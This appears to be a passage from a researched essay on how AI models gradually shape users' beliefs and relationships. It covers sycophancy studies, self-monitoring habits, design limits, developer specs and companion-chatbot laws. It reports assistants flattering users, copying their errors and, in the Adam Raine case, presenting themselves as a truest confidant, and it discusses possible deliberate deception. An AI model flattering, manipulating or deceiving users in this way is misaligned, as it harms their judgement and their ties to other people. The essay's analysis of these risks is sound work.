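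Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among other pupils, but the two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. When workshop pupils used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the school had assigned whole classes to the groups according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop did not cover sycophancy or when to avoid using AI.

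Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to deal with sycophancy. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience completed four tasks. In each, they ranked items by their usefulness in an imagined survival situation, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. After the second task, everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. About half then learned to keep their assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence, while the rest learned general prompting techniques.

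After the specific training, GPT-4o was less likely to rank people's wrong choices in the same positions that people had. But it repeated similar shares of wrong choices in both groups. Koyuturk and colleagues count the reduced copying as an improvement in the AI's advice, but it did not make people's final rankings significantly more accurate.

A simpler technique is to ask questions instead of making statements. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that this reduced sycophancy more than telling a model not to be sycophantic. The woman could ask why someone might go quiet after a quarrel, without first saying that her husband does it to punish her. The researchers tested this on models, so their results don't show whether people would remember to do it when upset.

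Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people using ChatGPT generally overestimated their performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes a broader programme of AI literacy to help people resist distorted beliefs, values and actions. A trial of this programme would need to measure what people do as well as how prepared they feel.

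### Which habits provide an independent check?

Researchers and users have also proposed habits that people can practise themselves. Habits that provide an independent check are useful even if the user's judgement has changed.

| Habit | Does it provide an independent check? | Have researchers tested it over weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive training | Only if it leads to checking an outside source | No, the proposed routines are untested |
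| Answering before consulting the AI | Yes, if the person keeps a record of the answer | No, mostly in single sessions |
| Writing down beliefs and goals in advance | Yes, for changes since the note | Not as a safeguard against AI influence |
| Regular unassisted work | Yes, for skills with a measurable result | One four-week study measured unaided skill, but did not test practice as a remedy |
| Asking people who knew you before | Partly, since they may have biases or have heard the AI's views from you | Not as a safeguard against AI influence |
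| Scheduled breaks | Yes for behaviour, less clearly for beliefs | One two-week break, but not repeated breaks |

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose simple rules for four points in a person's use of AI.

- *Before a conversation*, decide whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and consider how costly a mistake would be.
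- *During it*, respond to a sudden feeling of confidence by asking for the strongest counterargument.
- *Across weeks*, look for repeated questions and growing certainty, and treat rephrasing the same question as a reason to pause.
- *Before acting*, check an independent source, and wait before making a serious decision.

Some of these rules work only if the user notices a feeling, which people influenced by AI may not do. Weekly reviews and fixed waiting periods don't depend on noticing a feeling, because a calendar or a decision triggers them.

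*Answering first* has the most support from experiments. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reviews evidence that making people think before they see an AI's answer reduces overreliance, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people may start responding automatically to such prompts, as they do to repeated security warnings. They may also come to reflect only when prompted, without developing the habit themselves.

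If the woman writes down her view of a quarrel first, she should also keep it out of the chat until she has the assistant's answer. In the study by Koyuturk and colleagues, all participants ranked the items alone first. For every four additional wrong items in a person's first ranking, the AI's list contained about one more wrong item. Some items may have misled both people and the AI, but people's answers probably influenced its advice too.

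*A written record* can show that she has changed, but not whether her earlier view was right. It is most useful if she wrote it before the influence began. After a year of nightly conversations with an AI, she would learn more from old messages to her sister than from a new note about her marriage.

Testing people without AI can show that they have lost a skill. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study in which 67 people spent four weeks judging whether headlines and images were genuine. They were 21% more likely to be right with AI support, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3%. Quarrels have no correct answers to score against, so the woman would need a different measure, such as whether her husband felt she had listened to him during a quarrel she handled without the assistant.

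*People who knew her before* can remember things she has forgotten or now interprets differently. She would get a more independent answer if she asked her friend how she has changed before offering her own theory. If her sister has spent a year hearing the assistant's account of the marriage, her sister's view may no longer be very independent.

*Scheduled breaks* let a user compare what she does with and without the assistant. They may tell her less about her beliefs and standards, which the two-week deactivation trial did not test. Regular breaks might stop a habit from forming, or she might just wait for each one to end.

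### A user who set herself a reminder

An exchange on the online forum LessWrong shows how hard it is to decide when to stop. In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, an early 2025 essay, Alice Blair worried that people who rely on AI for much of their thinking could miss deliberate deception. Flattery is a different danger, but it raises the same question of who will decide when it has gone too far.

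Blair suggested several precautions and gave a weakness for each. Users could predict how a conversation might change their minds and scrutinise any other change more closely, but the AI could still steer them towards one of the outcomes they had predicted. They could favour actions that are easy to reverse, but this might stop them from making a necessary decision. They could also consult several models, but the models might all mislead them in the same way.

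In the comments, Blair expected to be able to use AI safely "for the next couple months ish" but to become uncomfortable with models at around the level of GPT-5. One reader asked Blair to review this after a couple of months, comparing the situation to a frog that says "this is fine!" until it has boiled. Another questioned leaving the decision until later, when Blair might already have used stronger models.

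Blair later agreed that the danger seemed closer, but still thought the models were too stupid for meaningful deception. Blair then set a reminder for three months ahead, with a link to the comment, and resolved to make such checks a habit.

The reminder set a date for reconsidering and preserved Blair's earlier opinion. But Blair had not said what evidence would be a reason to stop, so the review still depended on Blair's judgement on that date. Someone who was safe and someone an AI had deceived could both conclude that the models were not yet capable of deceiving them. A stopping rule based on observable events would make it harder to keep postponing the decision.

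### A sample protocol

The following illustrative protocol adapts these ideas for the woman with the strained marriage. Its dates and thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Monday 4 January 2027: record a starting point.** Without using the assistant, she writes down how she sees her marriage, what she wants from it and what kinds of influence she would object to. She reads an account of an old quarrel and rates her husband's behaviour from 0 to 10. She also counts her calls to her sister in December, and gives a friend a copy of everything.
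2. **The same day: make predictions.** She gives an 80% chance that she will still call her sister at least weekly in March, a 70% chance that her rating of the quarrel will change by no more than one point, and a 90% chance that she will not decide to leave her husband by 5 April.
3. **Every Sunday: count.** She notes how many nights she used the assistant and how often she called her sister. Each week, she also works through one disagreement without AI.
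4. **15 to 28 February: take a break.** She doesn't use an AI assistant for two weeks, and continues her Sunday counts.
5. **Monday 5 April: review.** She rates the same quarrel again before looking at her January answer. Her friend says what has changed, and then they compare her notes, counts and predictions.
6. **Stopping rule.** She stops using the assistant for personal conversations for four weeks if her calls fall below half their December rate for three weeks in a row, if she can't complete the February break, or if two of her three predictions prove wrong. Her friend checks the figures, and she may change the rule only at a review.

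A failed prediction doesn't prove that the assistant has harmed her. She might decide to leave her husband because she has learned something important about him. The rule therefore calls for a pause, so that she can discuss the change with people who know them both. The protocol should not delay her from seeking help or leaving if she is in danger at home.

The friend may also be biased, so the stopping rule relies on counts and written predictions. The protocol still can't separate the assistant's influence from everything else that happens between January and April, but it can show her that something has changed and make her stop to investigate before the change goes further.

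### Not using AI at all

One LessWrong reader objected that nearly all of Blair's precautions still involved using AI, and proposed another: "Don't talk to LLMs." The reader offered no argument for this, but wanted people deciding how much to use AI to remember that it was an option.

Complete abstinence spares someone who doubts her own judgement from having to keep deciding whether her use is still safe, and another person can easily tell whether she has kept to the rule. But she would lose any comfort or good advice the assistant provides, and abstinence would not undo the influence of the past year. She could also still pick up ideas from people who use AI, as Blair pointed out. At the April review, she could compare these drawbacks with what she actually missed during the two weeks in February.

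## Limits built into products and written into law

The user has to do all the work in the protocol, even on the nights when she least feels like it. Developers could share that work by changing the assistant so that it gains less influence over her or so that she notices the influence sooner.

### Design limits and how far researchers have tested them

| Design limit | How it should help | Closest test |
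|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking | Users have less reason to see the assistant as a friend they would miss | In a four-week trial, people with colder versions were less sad to stop and found them about as helpful |
| Less sycophancy | The assistant's agreement tells users something | In a three-week trial, people with a neutral version were more satisfied with their social interactions than people with a sycophantic one |
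| Asking questions before validating | Users consider the other side before the assistant takes theirs | None with users |
| Break reminders | Users get a moment to decide whether to go on | None of reminders, though one trial tested a two-week break |
| Caps on memory in emotional conversations | Familiarity builds up more slowly | In two trials, memory did not make people like the AI more or feel closer to it, but in one they may have disclosed more |
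| Pointing users to other people | Users keep confiding in friends and relatives | None |
| Notice when a task turns into emotional support | Users see a change they might have missed | None, though warning labels did not reliably reduce the influence of flattery |
| Training on ratings gathered weeks later | Training reflects consequences as well as first impressions | None |

The first two limits have the best support. Neither trial found that the warmer or more agreeable version improved people's wellbeing, so users seem to lose little on average when these traits are reduced. Companies may lose more, because people found moderately warm versions the most appealing, and over half of the people who compared three versions preferred the sycophantic one. A company that acted alone could lose users to its competitors, which is one argument for a law that applies to every company.

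An assistant can validate a feeling without endorsing the belief that comes with it. If the woman writes that her husband has gone quiet again to punish her, the assistant could acknowledge that this hurts, then ask what happened just before and whether he ever goes quiet for other reasons. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar example in which a user believes that television newscasters can read the user's thoughts. The approved reply asks about times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. But questions can also steer people, as when an assistant asks whether a husband often shows contempt. Researchers would therefore need to test particular kinds of question as well as the general practice of asking them.

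A break reminder usually depends on how long one session lasts. A woman who talks to an assistant for 20 minutes every night would never see a reminder set to appear after three hours. A monthly count would be better for noticing slow influence. It could show, for instance, that she had discussed her husband on 26 of the last 30 nights.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because they expect memory to speed up attachment. The two trials provide little evidence for this, though neither lasted long enough to test months of memory. A cap would also make gradual change harder to detect. If a user mentioned distress ten times over ten weeks, an assistant that forgets each conversation would treat every mention as the first. Developers could avoid this by keeping a dated record that the user can read but the assistant can't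 use to make its replies more intimate.

Shi and colleagues also want assistants to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. They put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on general-purpose assistants, which makes it hard to send accurate notices. Suppose a detector catches 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 conversations, it would send 27 correct notices and about 49 false ones, and users might learn to ignore all of them. A developer could wait for several emotional conversations before sending a notice, but by then the user might have begun to form a habit of turning to the assistant for support.

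Training on later ratings would change what counts as a good reply. As an invented example, suppose a developer scores replies as follows:

score = rating now + *w* × rating eight weeks later

A reply that takes the woman's side is rated 8 now and 3 later, while one that asks about her husband's side is rated 6 now and 7 later. The second reply scores higher overall once the weight *w* on the later rating exceeds 0.5. In practice, nobody could trace a rating in March to one reply in January. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to two versions of the assistant for eight weeks and comparing the overall results for each version.

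However, users' standards may have shifted by the time they give the later ratings, so waiting doesn't make those ratings an independent check. Developers would also need to measure outcomes that don't depend on users' opinions of the assistant, such as how often they talk to friends or how well they do a task alone.

### What developers commit to

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in a section on respecting real-world ties, bars the assistant from entering into a relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that root-level rules like this one cannot be overridden in any conversation, even if a user or outside developer asks.

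In the company's examples, when a user considers cutting off friends who never understand them, the approved reply suggests sharing those feelings with the friends, while the prohibited reply presents the assistant as more dependable. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the assistant should help them work out what changed and leave the decision to them. If a user is lonely, it should offer to talk, but not say that it wishes it could hold them.

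In a harder example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the assistant. In the approved reply, the assistant tells them this is fine as long as it doesn't affect their relationships or make them withdraw from what matters in life. The condition is sensible, but it relies on the user to notice the withdrawal, which a long attachment could make more difficult.

Another section bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. This wouldn't cover most of the influence described so far, since a sycophantic assistant follows the user's agenda. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also states that the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".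 Somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial, and users' approval is an unreliable guide.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that the company tries to train into Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing, avoid sycophancy, and not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

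Askell and colleagues explain why they don't require Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs, and act that way in other situations. Periodically prompting users to call a friend carries a similar risk if the prompt appears whether or not they have a friend to call.

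They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The standard is harder to apply to emotional reliance because a year of conversations may have shaped the person's reflection, a difficulty that Christman's account of autonomy also faces. It is easier to apply if the user said in advance what kind of reliance she wanted.

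The constitution also has a section on epistemic autonomy, people's ability to form beliefs through their own reasoning. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. This heuristic could catch deliberate persuasion but is less likely to catch unintended drift, such as replies that become slightly more sympathetic each night. Askell and colleagues accept that people may depend on AI for information, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

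Developers have published some tests of whether their models behave as intended. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 requirements of the Model Spec.

1. Researchers wrote each conversation with AI help, along with a short statement of what compliance would mean.
2. The tested model replied.
3. GPT-5 Thinking graded the reply five times from 1 to 7, and the researchers took the median.
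4. A median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against relying heavily on the absolute figures, since they don't account for how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The test also averages fewer than three conversations per requirement, so it provides little evidence about any one commitment, such as the rule on real-world ties. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations as future work.

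OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by 65% to 80%, based on internal tests and clinicians' reviews. All these evaluations, like Anthropic's figures on sycophancy in relationship guidance, measure replies, so a developer could meet every target without knowing whether its users saw their friends less than they had a year earlier.

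### What the laws require

In October 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots. New York had passed a similar law that spring.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (General Business Law, sections 1700–1704) |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Systems that can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
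| Duties towards all users | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Disclose that users are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Duties towards known minors | Remind them every three hours to take a break; take steps to prevent sexually explicit material | No separate duties |
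| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |

Both definitions describe relationships that develop over many conversations, but the duties mostly apply within a single conversation. A company could comply fully while the woman gradually stopped ringing her sister. She already knows that her assistant is AI, and a label saying so made no significant difference to how people judged a sycophantic chatbot. The suicide protocols address a more urgent danger and are valuable whether or not the laws also deal with gradual change.

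It is less clear whether the laws cover her assistant. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so one that people also confide in may not be exempt. Shi and colleagues consider the definition reasonably broad but want it to clearly include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. New York's definition depends on what a system is designed to simulate, so a company could argue that it designed its assistant for work.

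China's measures on anthropomorphic AI services, in force since July 2026, come closer to regulating cumulative change. They prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, according to Bye and Kuhlmann. In the draft it published for comment in December 2025, China's internet regulator also told providers to assess how dependent users were becoming, intervene when they found signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use.

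A company may find it hard to prove that it has not engineered dependence, and it can easily avoid the question by removing its companion feature. Two large Chinese services did this, which distressed some users. Therefore, a rule against creating dependence also needs to say how companies should treat people who are already attached, for example by requiring notice and a gradual transition.

### Regulating and measuring change over months

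Shi and colleagues propose changing this approach so that laws cover AI systems according to how people use them, not what companies designed them for, and address how people's support-seeking changes over time. They base the first change on the shift in preferences during the month-long ChatGPT trial.

For the second, they would require companies to tell new users that the AI may provide emotional support and could make them less inclined to turn to other people. Users would see this notice before the assistant had influenced their judgement. But a user might click past it and have no reason to remember it a year later. The notice would be more useful if the company also asked her whom she currently confides in and let her look at her answer later.

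They also want companies to stop optimising emotional conversations for engagement measures such as time spent and return visits. They illustrate the danger with US Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had gradually presented itself as his truest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. The testimony can't establish that engagement targets produced those replies. Some of them resemble replies that OpenAI's later Model Spec prohibits, so checking single messages might have caught them, but such checks would miss an assistant that took a friend's place without ever claiming to.

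Finally, Shi and colleagues propose that regulators require independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human contact or more loneliness across the population. These audits would have the same problem as the surveys, since lonely people may use AI more. The audits would be more informative if companies released changes to randomly chosen groups first, so that auditors could compare those groups with everyone else. Shi and colleagues don't report tests of any of their proposals.

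Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of long-term effects on people, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that use the results.

Questionnaires on loneliness, dependence and values already exist, but people won't fill them in every week for years. A model could instead estimate a person's answers from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates can be biased, and that someone who doesn't mention distress may still feel it. They also suggest tracking the estimates over time and looking for turning points, such as a sudden acceleration in how often someone voices hopelessness. An assistant could change its behaviour once a measure crossed a threshold.

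No single source of data would be enough, so Mitchell and colleagues would combine trials and donated chat histories with simulations in which a language model plays the user. Simulations let researchers study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone. But simulated users become less realistic over long periods, and they can't reveal kinds of harm that are absent from the model's training data. Simulations could help researchers decide which harms to look for, but measuring how often those harms occur would require data from real people.

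Mitchell and colleagues propose turning long-term measures into rewards or constraints for training. A constraint seems safer when the measure comes from a person's writing, because if a developer rewarded low estimates of loneliness, the assistant might learn to discourage people from mentioning loneliness.

### The privacy cost of tracking users

A company can't notice that someone is changing unless it knows what she was like before. It would need a record of her marriage, moods and friendships, which advertisers, hackers and her spouse's divorce lawyer would all want. The people with the most reason to want protection from an assistant's influence may also be harmed most if such a record leaks.

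Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, in which a user's device adds random noise to data before sending it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many people see their friends less than they did in January. Each device tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the true answer, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. If the true share of yes answers is *p*, the share the auditor receives is:

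*q* = *p*/2 + 1/4

If 30% of the reports are yes, about 10% of people really see their friends less. The auditor learns this without being able to tell whether any particular yes is true.

The protection weakens with repetition. A person whose true answer is yes will report yes 75% of the time, and one whose true answer is no will report yes 25% of the time. If the device added fresh noise every week, a year of reports would reveal a person's true answer. Studies of slow change need repeated measurements, so they weaken this protection more than a single survey would.

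The noise also prevents the company from warning her, since it can't tell that she is one of the 10%. If a log were stored only on her own device, the device could warn her without informing the company, though anyone who shared the device might read the log. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dynamic consent, which means asking people for consent again as a study goes on, because someone who agreed to share conversations about recipes may not want to share later ones about her husband.

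### Paternalism and the loss of real comfort

Adults choose friends, novels and religions that change them, and most people would object if a company or government interfered with those choices for their own good. Restrictions can also remove benefits. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that companion systems have supported isolated people and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students. It argues that suppressing warmth for everyone would remove such benefits without preventing the harm, because even a cool assistant can draw someone away from other people if it is available without limit. Users might also move to models that nobody oversees. Some users in China have tried to rebuild their AI partners on other apps, although nobody has measured how many people switch or whether they end up worse off.

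Protecting only certain groups has its own problems. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. If the strictest rules always apply, people with several difficulties get the most restrictions. A list of protected groups also misses people whose lives change, such as a woman who was coping well in January and lost her job in March. Xu and colleagues make a partial exception for children, because an AI can shape what a child expects of relationships without any sign in the conversation.

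They propose that an assistant respond to the situation instead of permanently labeling users. It would consider the user's current state, the subject, the direction the relationship is taking and product features such as memory. It would become more careful if, for example, a user began to describe it as the only one who understands her, and less careful once that had passed. The framework still needs testing with users, and it doesn't solve the privacy problem, since an assistant can't judge the direction of a relationship without keeping some history.

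Developers already decide how warm, agreeable and forgetful an assistant is, which partly answers the charge that limits are paternalistic. Every setting influences users, so making the default less sycophantic doesn't replace a free choice with an imposed one. Users could still change the default. A ban on emotional conversations is much harder to defend, because it removes the choice.

A user can also choose her own limits. If she sets a weekly cap in January and the assistant reminds her of it in June, the company is enforcing her decision. She might have good reasons to change her mind by June. A waiting period of a few days before she can raise the cap would respect both her original decision and her new one, and would be easy to test.

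The loss of comfort is a stronger objection for some people than for others. The four-week trial found that warmer AI did not improve wellbeing on average, but some participants may have benefited a lot, and the trial did not specifically recruit people with nobody else to talk to. Making the AI less sycophantic and having it ask more questions would still let such a person talk to it at midnight, whereas a shutdown would not.

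### Do institutions know enough to restrict these bonds?

Bye and Kuhlmann object that companies and regulators treat people who bond with an AI as confused, without showing that they are. They say an institution must presume people competent to report their own experience, show sufficient grounds before overriding those reports, and stay open to correction. They argue that current rules and design choices reverse this. A user who disagrees risks having her disagreement treated as another symptom. The harm is greatest for neurodivergent people and others whose ways of relating have long been treated by institutions as disorders.

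They accept that some companies exploit attachment and that institutions have a duty of care. Their objection applies more to some of the limits discussed here than to others, because they distinguish limiting what a product does from telling a person how to interpret her own experience. Ending the use of engagement targets and training an assistant to flatter less both limit the product. A message telling the woman that her sense of being understood is an illusion would interpret her experience for her, and would need much stronger grounds.

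Presuming users competent also doesn't make them authorities on everything. The woman knows better than any regulator whether her conversations comfort her, but she can't tell whether they have made her sister seem harder to talk to, because she can't observe the year she would have had without those conversations. A psychologist who used the same assistant would be in the same position, so saying this doesn't imply that she is naive.

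But regulators can't observe that year either. The four-week trials of relationship-seeking AI and of ChatGPT found changes in attachment or preferences but no clear evidence of harm to wellbeing. This evidence justifies reversible limits on how products behave, particularly limits that take little away from users, but not a general ban on emotional bonds with AI. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that doctors who prescribe potentially addictive drugs screen individual patients instead of presuming they will all become dependent. A regulator could take similar care by publishing its evidence, consulting the people who would lose something under a restriction, and setting a date when the restriction lapses unless new evidence supports it.
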